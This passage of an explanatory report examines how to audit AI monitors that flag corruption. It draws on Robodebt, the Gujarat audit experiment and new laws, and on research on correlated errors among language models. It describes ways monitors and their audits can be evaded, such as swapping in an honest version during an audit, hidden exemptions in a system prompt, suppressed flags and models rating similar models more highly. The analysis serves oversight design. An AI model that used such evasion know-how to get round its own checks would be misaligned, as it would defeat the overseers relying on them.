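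AI makes the question harder. A subpostmaster with the full records could in theory have added up the transactions and found the mistake, but no one can check a language model's flag that way. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of researchers on AI in criminal justice, recommended stricter scrutiny for evidence from probabilistic AI systems, with the burden on the prosecution. This seems right for flags that lead to a trial, but would be excessive for those that only prompt an auditor to read a file.

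### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and also did not use modern AI, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported to the benefits agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The tax figures were annual, so the software spread them evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits in the second half. He correctly reported that he had no income while on benefits. The software counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight of the year and calculated that he owed money. Officials used to investigate such mismatches before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, they largely left it to the recipient to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

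The government conceded in a 2019 court case that averaging was not a lawful basis for such a debt. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

Unlike Horizon, which had faults its designers never intended, Robodebt's software did what its designers had asked, so a search for bugs would have found nothing wrong. A tester could have exposed the problem in an afternoon by planting the case of an invented person who had worked for half the year and owed nothing, then checking whether the software sent a bill.

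### Testing the people who check the flags

Human review often fails to correct a machine's errors, so requiring a person to approve every flag may not prevent another Robodebt. Caputo describes automation bias, the tendency to defer to an algorithm's recommendation even when one's job is to check it. An official may approve case after case without thinking about any of them.

This happens for ordinary reasons. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 5,850 flags in the example would take one person most of a working year. Reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, so they don't improve. They will also be blamed if they overrule the monitor and clear a corrupt contract, but can defend a wrong decision by saying they followed the monitor. And they may have no independent information. For example, an auditor who counted the cash in a branch and compared it with Horizon's figure would have confirmed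 the false shortfall.

Caputo proposes several tests of the reviewers themselves. An agency can record how often each official overrides the system, look for approvals too fast to involve real checking, and audit a random selection of decisions. It can also require written reasons for the highest-stakes decisions. These proposals are not experimental findings, and they would need adapting for a corruption monitor.

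Override rates are the easiest to misread. In the example, 85% of the flags are false alarms, so a perfect reviewer would override the monitor 85% of the time. An official who never overrides it is clearly not reviewing anything. One who closed every flag unread would be right 85% of the time, but would let all 900 corrupt contracts through. The agency needs to estimate the correct override rate, from random audits or planted cases, before it can tell whether a reviewer's rate is suspicious.

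Review speed is a cruder test. An official who closes 90 flags in an hour has spent an average of 40 seconds on each, which isn't long enough to read a tender. But he can defeat the test by leaving files open longer, so it will catch careless reviewers more often than corrupt ones.

Random re-checks work better. A second auditor reviews a closed file without knowing what the first one decided. If the first auditor has been closing everything, a re-check of 20 of those files has a 96% chance of including at least one corrupt contract. This takes far less work than searching the unflagged contracts, because corruption is much more common among the flagged ones.

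A bribed reviewer who is otherwise diligent is harder to catch. If he wrongly closes ten flags and rightly closes about 5,000, a re-check of 20 closed flags has only about a 4% chance of including one of the ten. The agency can make bribery harder by assigning flags to reviewers at random, so that a supplier can't know whom to bribe. It can then compare reviewers' decisions on the same supplier. If one reviewer closes every flag on that supplier while his colleagues uphold a third of theirs, the agency can reopen the files he closed.

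### Do audit firms measure what AI does to their audits?

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, reviewed how the six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) check their own automated tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that the firms did "no formal monitoring" to quantify how these tools affected the quality of audits. Firms that monitored the tools at all mainly counted how many audit teams used them, typically for licensing purposes.

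The firms tested the tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result or by reviewing its code. But only two of the six recorded a tool's limitations on the form that certified it for use. Most recertified a tool only after it changed, and they generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice that a change called for a new check. One firm required recertification at least every three years.

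The finding is about automated tools in general, and only some of them used AI. The firms supplied their information in the spring of 2024, when they were using generative AI mostly for chatbots and similar help for staff. They told the FRC that they were working on better monitoring. The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents that covers the risks to audit quality, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. Without measurements, the firms couldn't have said with any confidence in 2024 whether the tools had made audits better or worse.

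An audit firm could test how a new tool affects the number of errors its auditors miss by choosing at random which of its similar audits use the tool. Experienced auditors would then repeat part of the work in both groups, without knowing which audits had used the tool, and count the errors that the original teams had missed. This would be expensive, and some clients might object to being in the group without the tool. Audit firms should still be willing to pay for such a test of their own software, because their business is checking other companies' figures.

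## Outside audits of the monitor

A private audit firm, a national audit office, a court or a team of researchers could check an AI monitor from outside. Any of them would need information that only the operator holds and an income that the operator can't cut off.

### What the auditor has to see and be free to do

An auditor who reads only the operator's published figures can catch some kinds of cheating, and each further kind of access exposes others:

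| What the auditor can use | What it can expose | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published counts of tenders and flags | Tenders that never reached the monitor, or a sudden fall in flags | Who closed a particular flag, and why |
| The auditor's own test tenders | An exemption for a supplier whose name the auditor tries | An exemption for a supplier nobody tries |
| Rules, system prompt and all past versions | A written exception and the date somebody added it | A bias the model learned in training |
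| Training data and the origin of each label | Agencies that investigators left alone | Wrongdoing that nobody recorded |
| Logs of flags, replies and decisions | A flag that somebody closed without new evidence | A deal made over lunch |

The auditor has to choose the tests. An operator who supplies 200 sample tenders can pick the ones that his monitor handles well.

Auditors need the freedom to publish as much as they need access. Suppose a bad monitor has a 30% chance of getting a favourable report from any one auditor. An operator who commissions three audits and can withhold the ones he dislikes has a 66% chance of getting at least one favourable report to show parliament. To prevent this, the auditor could announce each audit before it starts and publish the result whatever it is, after giving the operator a few weeks to correct factual errors and fix security holes.

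The remaining condition is that the operator should neither choose nor pay the auditor. The best evidence for this comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced outside environmental audits because inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm, which measured their air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

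Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

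The sample was all 473 plants that the audit rules covered in two regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, on unannounced visits that usually came within a couple of weeks.
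- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors apparently often wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention. Some 73% of their figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures.

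Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to around 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported compliance less often at the plants they were assigned by lot. So the reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

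Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that puts different pollutants on one scale. J-PAL, the researchers' own network, gives the fall as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and part of the estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is still more than chance would easily explain.

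The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think this reflects how the regulator punished violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

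The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no comparison group received the other changes without it. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might weaken after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

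The regulator approved a revised scheme in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL says software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can choose who audits a given plant.

India's government adopted random assignment nationally in 2025, but a government officer's report overrides the auditor's if the two conflict. A critique by two law students in Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, describes this override. The officer must give written reasons and get approval from a senior official. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. An override might be a reasonable protection against a corrupt auditor of a private factory, but it would also let the government overrule audits of a monitor it runs itself.

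### What would carry over to an AI monitor

Random assignment works because an auditor can't win more audits by being lenient. This should hold even if only three firms are qualified to audit a monitor. But a firm that earns €200,000 from the audit might also sell the state €5 million of consulting a year, and it could still be lenient to protect those contracts. The country could exclude firms with large government contracts. If that left no eligible firms, as it might in a small country, it could invite foreign firms or another country's audit office.

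Central payment is harder to copy when the government operates the monitor. In Gujarat the money came from a fund that the plants didn't control, but the operator's colleagues would control a fund in the finance ministry. Parliament could instead fix the audit budget for several years, so that a minister couldn't cut it after a bad report.

Repeat checks should work better for software than for smokestack emissions. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest college may get different readings. Two teams that run the same tender through the same version of a rule-based monitor should get identical results, and they would need to explain any mismatch. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the teams would have to compare many runs.

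The accuracy bonus suits only part of the auditor's job. It could reward an auditor whose estimate of the false-alarm rate matches a second team's. But an auditor who found a hidden exemption that the second team missed would seem inaccurate and lose the bonus. It would be better to pay a flat fee for finding hidden exemptions and judge the work by the evidence the auditor provides.

The Gujarat study also provides little evidence about large bribes. An auditor who fell from the best-paid group to the worst-paid lost 17,500 rupees per audit, or about $350. A supplier protecting a contract worth millions could easily cover that loss, so the threat of losing a licence or going to prison would have to be the main deterrent.

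Finally, auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. The operator of an AI monitor could likewise load an honest version for the audit and switch back afterwards. Unannounced tests would make the swap riskier, but the auditor would still need proof that the tested version is the one in use.

### Who could do the job

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine audit regimes, mostly American, to work out who should audit advanced AI. The regimes range from aircraft certification to company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or poorly understood, claims were expensive to verify, and the information was sensitive.

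They recommend a similar division for AI developers. Public bodies would carry out safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight would check security and management, and run tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this. Their study describes how audit regimes differ but doesn't measure which ones find more faults.

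This division would suit a bank that uses AI to watch its traders. It fits a government monitor less well, because Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as the most independent auditors, and here the government is the party under audit. AKSHI, for example, ran Diella under the Albanian prime minister's authority, so an auditor from another of his offices would not have been much more independent than AKSHI itself.

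A national audit office that reports to parliament is usually a better choice. It tends to have a legal right to government records, and it can return every year to check whether the operator has fixed the problems it found. But it may struggle to pay AI specialists, and if it uses the monitor to find leads for its own work, it has an interest in defending the monitor.

Choosing a public body to audit the monitor has become harder in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo explains. The president could now more easily remove an agency head who criticised a monitor that the president liked. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is a safer choice, but its workload would be large. Caputo counts 445 uses of AI that federal agencies classed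 as "high-impact". If each audit took two auditors three months, auditing every use once would take more than 220 person-years.

As the Horizon case showed, courts have the strongest power to get records, since they can punish a refusal. But somebody has to sue first, and judges usually decide only the legal question in front of them. Albania's Constitutional Court may settle who answers for Diella's decisions without anyone testing whether Diella works.

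Licensed private firms can hire specialists quickly and have experience with confidential files. But a firm that wants the client to hire it again has a reason to be lenient, which was the weakness exposed in Gujarat.

Researchers are often the cheapest auditors, and they can advance their careers by finding faults. They can check published criteria freely, as campaigners did in Ukraine. If the criteria are secret, they need the operator's permission, and an operator who dislikes their results can refuse the next request.

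In what is probably the most promising arrangement, the audit office would hold the legal right of access and publish the report, a firm drawn by lot would do the technical work, and researchers would repeat a sample of the tests. To sway the audit, a supplier would then have to influence several bodies with different employers, although the audit office could still weaken the process by asking for too little.

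### What the law requires so far

In 2022 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of algorithm auditors that is unrelated to Krishnan's later blog post of the same name. They found that AI audits lacked agreed definitions and standards, which made it hard to verify a company's claim that an auditor had examined its system. Their recommendations included compulsory independent audits, disclosure of the main findings, and formal evaluation of the auditors, possibly through accreditation.

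California has since done more to regulate AI auditors than to require audits. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits in the state must register with a government agency, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The requirement covers audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved organisations.

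AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from taking a job where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the audited organisation within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

These are sensible rules, but they resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, where auditors also needed certification and risked losing it. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". But the rules that Mondaq describes still let the company choose its auditor, and a company that picks and pays its auditor has considerable influence over the findings.

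Neither law requires an audit, although having one can help a company limit its liability for harm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told CIO Dive that she saw the framework as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, and raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced AI.

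California can make audits compulsory. Another of its new laws, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A third, SB 947, is closer to the case of AI monitors inside firms, because it stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. A manager would therefore have to take part in any decision to dismiss an employee whom the monitor had flagged. This helps protect staff from false alarms, but it gives outsiders no right to find out how often the monitor is wrong or whether it leaves out the directors.

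President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at the companies, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It concerns AI developers' conduct, so a government that bought a model from one of them could write a system prompt that exempts a favoured supplier without breaching the accord.

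The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to uses it lists as "high-risk". Operators of these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, with the ability to override or stop them. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so it would cover many monitors inside firms. It also includes some law enforcement uses, such as assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime. It doesn't name procurement monitoring, so a system that flags tenders and companies for an audit office would probably fall outside it. Even for most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance and doesn't have to involve an outside body.

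| Measure | Does it require an outside audit? | Monitor run by a government | Monitor used inside a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No, they regulate who may perform one | Only if somebody commissions a covered audit | Only if somebody commissions a covered audit |
| White House accord | It provides for one, but can't be enforced | Not covered | Covers the developers that signed, not firms that use their models |
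| EU AI Act | Usually not | Depends on the use, and tender checks are probably outside the high-risk list | Human oversight if it evaluates workers, from December 2027 |

So none of these measures gives an independent auditor a general right to test a government's corruption monitor. Older laws fill part of the gap, because they already let many national audit offices examine any public programme. But the power to read files and interview officials may not include the power to run test cases on a vendor's software, and a parliament should settle this before the first dispute. Private firms have no such watchdog, so a company that uses AI to detect bribery by its own staff can usually decide whether an outsider ever checks the system.

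### Access through the contract

Until the law changes, the contract between the operator and the software's supplier may be the only way to get outside auditors access. The best time for the operator to ask for it is before signing, when several suppliers are still competing for the work. A government that has already dismissed its own tender experts will have little bargaining power.

A useful audit clause would name the auditor, or the body that appoints one, and allow unannounced tests of the version in use. It would require the supplier to keep old versions and logs for a fixed number of years, including after the contract ends. It should also forbid any restriction on publishing the findings except a short delay to fix security faults. It needs a penalty, such as the right to withhold payment, because a supplier with something to hide may prefer a lawsuit to an inspection.

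The clause also has to bind subcontractors. Diella reportedly runs on OpenAI's models, so AKSHI could not give an auditor the model itself, even if it had promised to. A small country may be unable to get access to the model from a large American firm. It could still insist on fixed model versions, advance notice of changes and unlimited test queries, which would be enough for most of the tests in this section's first table.

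A serious weakness of a contractual audit right is that it belongs to the operator, who may have something to hide. If a corrupt official and the supplier both benefit from a monitor that doesn't report wrongdoing, neither will invoke the audit clause. The contract should therefore let the audit office enforce the clause directly. Preferably, a law should give the office that right whatever the contract says.

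### Trade secrets and security

Suppliers often object that an audit would reveal their trade secrets, and operators often say it would help criminals evade the monitor. Both concerns have some basis, because a competitor could profit from a supplier's code, and a bidder who knew the exact threshold for a suspicious price could stay just below it.

But these are reasons to restrict who sees the details, as other industries do. One of Stein and colleagues' cases is cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, where the information is highly sensitive and a failure could be catastrophic, yet inspections still go ahead. Public bodies collect much of the evidence and judge it, and their staff can hold security clearances. A list of warning signs for rigged tenders is unlikely to need more protection than a reactor's defences.

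An auditor could examine a supplier's code on the supplier's own premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only the findings. The public could then learn that the monitor missed 40 of 100 planted cases, or that it treated one supplier more leniently than its competitors, without learning the price threshold. Cryptographers have also developed ways to check some claims about a model without revealing the model.

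Someone other than the operator should decide what is too secret for the auditor to see. AKSHI classified as state secrets some of the contracts that prosecutors are now investigating, and an agency with that power could also classify its monitor's logs. A judge with a security clearance could settle disputes over access within a fixed time. If the operator still refused access, the audit office could publish the refusal and stop treating the absence of an alert about a tender as evidence that the tender was free of corruption.

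## Several monitors under rival control

An operator can safely refuse an auditor access only while he runs the sole monitor. He loses some of his power if people with opposed interests run monitors on the same records. The government, the opposition, the audit office and a group of campaigners could each run one. To hide a rigged tender, a supplier would have to keep all four quiet, and at least one would probably gain from exposing him. Unlike the guards in Hurwicz's circle, who watch one another, these operators all watch the tenders.

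Two copies of the same software would be enough to expose a suppressed flag. If the ministry deletes its flag on a friend's tender, the opposition's copy still raises one. But identical copies miss the same contracts, so catching the software's own mistakes requires monitors that make different ones.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of corrupt contracts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In general, if each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

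m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is the share of contracts both monitors would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the increase from shared mistakes. The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the monitors always miss the same contracts. At a correlation of 0.5, both monitors miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, of contracts. Adding the second monitor then cuts misses by 45%, rather than the 90% its operator may have hoped for.

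Shared mistakes also make monitors look better than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 corrupt contracts and the correlation is 0.5. Each monitor catches 900, and 855 of these are the same contracts. The office could estimate the total from this overlap, as it can with tips. Since the second monitor caught 95% of the 900 that the first one found, the estimate would be about 947. The two monitors found 945 between them, so the office would conclude that they had missed about two contracts, when they had actually missed 55.

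### One flag or a majority

Somebody has to decide how many monitors must flag a contract to start an inquiry. The table assumes three monitors with independent errors, each of which misses 10% of corrupt contracts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The last column covers suppliers who have bribed one monitor's operator to keep quiet.

| Flags needed | Corrupt contracts missed | Honest contracts investigated | Missed if one operator keeps quiet |
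|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 19% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 100% |

The any-flag rule is by far the best protection against bribery, but it requires many auditors. An honest contract escapes investigation only if all three monitors pass it, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. With 100,000 contracts, of which 1% are corrupt, the three monitors would flag about 15,100, and fewer than 7% of those would be corrupt. At two days each, full checks would occupy 136 auditors for a year. A majority rule would need only 15 auditors, and 58% of the contracts it flagged would be corrupt, but a supplier who bribed two of the three operators would never be flagged.

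The any-flag rule also lets one hostile operator force an inquiry into any company he dislikes. Under a majority rule, he would also need one of the other two monitors to raise a false alarm, which happens with about 10% of honest contracts.

A reasonable compromise would give every flagged contract a quick look and reserve full inquiries for those with two flags. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 15,100 contracts would take two people about a year. The operators should also file their flags simultaneously and under seal with someone such as a court registrar. Otherwise a bribed operator could wait to see whether any rival had flagged a tender and stay silent only if none had.

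Comparing the filings later would help to identify a bribed operator. Suppose one monitor normally flags 80% of the contracts that both of its rivals flag, but has flagged none of ten such contracts with one supplier. This would happen by chance about once in ten million times. The supplier's paperwork might have caused the same error each time, so an auditor would have to rerun the monitor on the ten contracts before accusing anybody.

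### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a voting system takes the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped that the versions would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

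The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Irvine program failed only 97 times, but a Virginia program also failed on 94 of those tests, so it would have been almost useless as a check on the Irvine program.

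The students had trouble with the same parts of the problem. Several compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unreliable when precision is limited. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

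Knight and Leveson's experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the students who wrote the programs had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it doesn't work. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

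The same thing would probably happen with corruption monitors. Some specifications read like sound engineering but fit only one supplier, and these are hard for anybody to recognise, no matter who wrote the monitor's software.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

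These percentages are not values of ρ, since they count only questions that both models got wrong. They still give reason to doubt that rival developers' models will make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 130 models. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

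Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One marker rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another company as 67% correct, although the larger one was better. A supplier who drafts bids with the same model that the monitor uses might therefore get higher marks, though the study didn't test this.

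Newer studies measure ρ directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as right. On 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two further sets of items, the best single model beat the majority vote.

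Kohli converts a panel of k models into an equivalent number of independent votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the models. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes. People disagreed about some of the items, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 votes.

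A panel of monitors can be useful even if its members tend to make the same errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single member. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so in that study, changing the model helped more than changing the prompt.

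The most recent evidence is less encouraging, because leading models often made the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three companies' models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, nearly eight times as often as if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, which anyone can download and run.

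The table puts these correlations into the formula for two monitors that each miss 10% of corrupt contracts:

| Models compared | Correlation | Share both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
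| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

Small models are much less accurate, so the second row makes them look better than they are. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, they were right only 66% of the time. With the formula adjusted for unequal error rates, a leading model and a small one would still both be wrong on only about 3.6% of pairs, compared with about 4.8% for two leading models. The small model is therefore a better partner for catching mistakes than a second leading model, but its own errors could overwhelm the office with false alarms under an any-flag rule.

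None of these researchers tested the models on tenders, and a correlation measured on one task may not hold for another. Rival operators should measure it on their own planted cases. They might do better to combine different kinds of monitor, since a rule that compares prices and a language model that reads specifications should be less likely to miss the same contracts.

### Rosie and the deputies' expenses

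Brazil has had a monitor outside government control since September 2016, when campaigners launched Operação Serenata de Amor to check the expense claims of members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of congress. According to Serenata de Amor, it belonged to a programme run by the campaign group Open Knowledge Brasil, and contributors across the country maintained its open-source software.

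Its main program, Rosie, downloaded the claims congress published and compared them with data on companies. LATINNO's *Operation "Love Serenade"* explains that Rosie gave each claim a probability of being irregular and a list of reasons. Volunteers reviewed the flags before making a complaint. HackerNoon's *How an Artificial Intelligence Project Is Helping to Make Brazilian Politicians More* reports that two members had each claimed for 13 meals on a single day, and that another was filling 30 tanks of petrol a month.

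Rights CoLab's *Operação Serenata de Amor* reports that Rosie flagged more than 8,000 suspicious reimbursements, worth nearly $700,000 in total. It calls these cases fraudulent, but a flag doesn't prove fraud. The project reported more than 600 of them to the Chamber, involving over 200 officials and about $70,000. So fewer than one flag in ten became a complaint, and the average complaint concerned a little over $100.

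These figures may help explain why the effect was limited. Rosie could process three million receipts, but volunteers had to check the flags in their spare time. The complaints then went to the Chamber, which had already paid the claims. Outsiders could embarrass a deputy but couldn't order him to repay anything. They also depended on the Chamber for their data, and expense claims wouldn't reveal a bribe over a motorway contract.

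Money was another weakness. The first public appeal raised 30% more than its target, but that paid for only 90 days of work. By 2022 the team was working on Querido Diário, a project to make municipal records easier to use.

Still, Rosie's findings were very hard to suppress. Serenata de Amor's *How it works* describes a public list of suspicious claims, a searchable dashboard and automatic posts on Twitter. If a deputy had bribed one volunteer to ignore a flag, everyone else could still have seen it online. But the project had no right to an answer. A law could require the body that receives a complaint from a recognised outside monitor to reply publicly, with reasons, within, say, 30 days. It should also cap the number of complaints, or one campaign with a bad monitor could take up all the staff's time.

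### One monitor, several keys

Rivals can also share control of a single monitor. Each party signs files with its own secret digital key, producing a signature that others can check but not forge. The monitor's computers load a new version, system prompt or list of exemptions only if at least k of the n parties have signed it.

Suppose there are five keyholders: the procurement ministry, the largest opposition party, the audit office, the courts' administration and a campaign group. Any three can approve a change by signing it. A supplier who bribes the ministry's engineer gets one signature and needs two more from people who may dislike the ministry. Blocking a change also takes three holders, because the remaining two can't approve it on their own.

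In general, forcing a change takes k holders and blocking one takes n − k + 1. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of being willing to serve a corrupt supplier, the rules compare as follows:

| Signatures required | Chance that enough would sign a corrupt change | Chance that enough would block a needed one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
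| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys to update the monitor balances the two dangers, and updates are still possible if two holders lose their keys. If all five keys were required, one lost key would block all updates.

Deadlock can happen without corruption. Suppose parliament raises the value above which a purchase needs an open tender, so the monitor needs an update. The ministry and the courts sign. The opposition and the campaigners refuse until the ministry accepts another check they want, and the audit office can't sign because its head has just resigned. With only two signatures, the old version keeps running and flags purchases that are now legal. A deadlock also helps anyone the missing check would have caught. One remedy is to let a judge decide after 30 days whether the law requires the update, but not choose among policies.

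The rule fails if one faction controls three seats. The governing party already has the ministry. Its majority in parliament may choose the head of the audit office, and a minister's ally may pay the campaign group's rent. One person can then get any exemption approved, even though the seats still have five separate holders. When allocating seats, parliament should therefore consider who appoints, pays and can dismiss each holder.

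Requiring four signatures would stop this faction from exempting its friends, as long as both remaining holders refused. But the faction could still block every new check. It would make more sense to require different numbers of signatures for different changes. Removing a check or exempting somebody could take four, while two holders could add a general check for 30 days. The faction could let that check lapse, but would have to do so in public. Replacing a keyholder should take at least four signatures; otherwise any three holders could expel the other two.

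Signatures give little protection if the keyholders don't understand what they are signing. Each keyholder should have its own technical adviser and see the old and new versions run on the same tenders. The host must also be unable to run an unsigned version on another computer. Even then, all five keyholders rely on one monitor and share its mistakes, a problem that rival monitors would at least partly avoid.

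### What the rivals may have in common

Rivals who buy from different companies may still get nearly the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If a government bought one and an opposition party bought the other, they would have little more than one independent monitor between them. Contracts should require suppliers to name the underlying model, and operators should compare the monitors' errors before treating them as independent.

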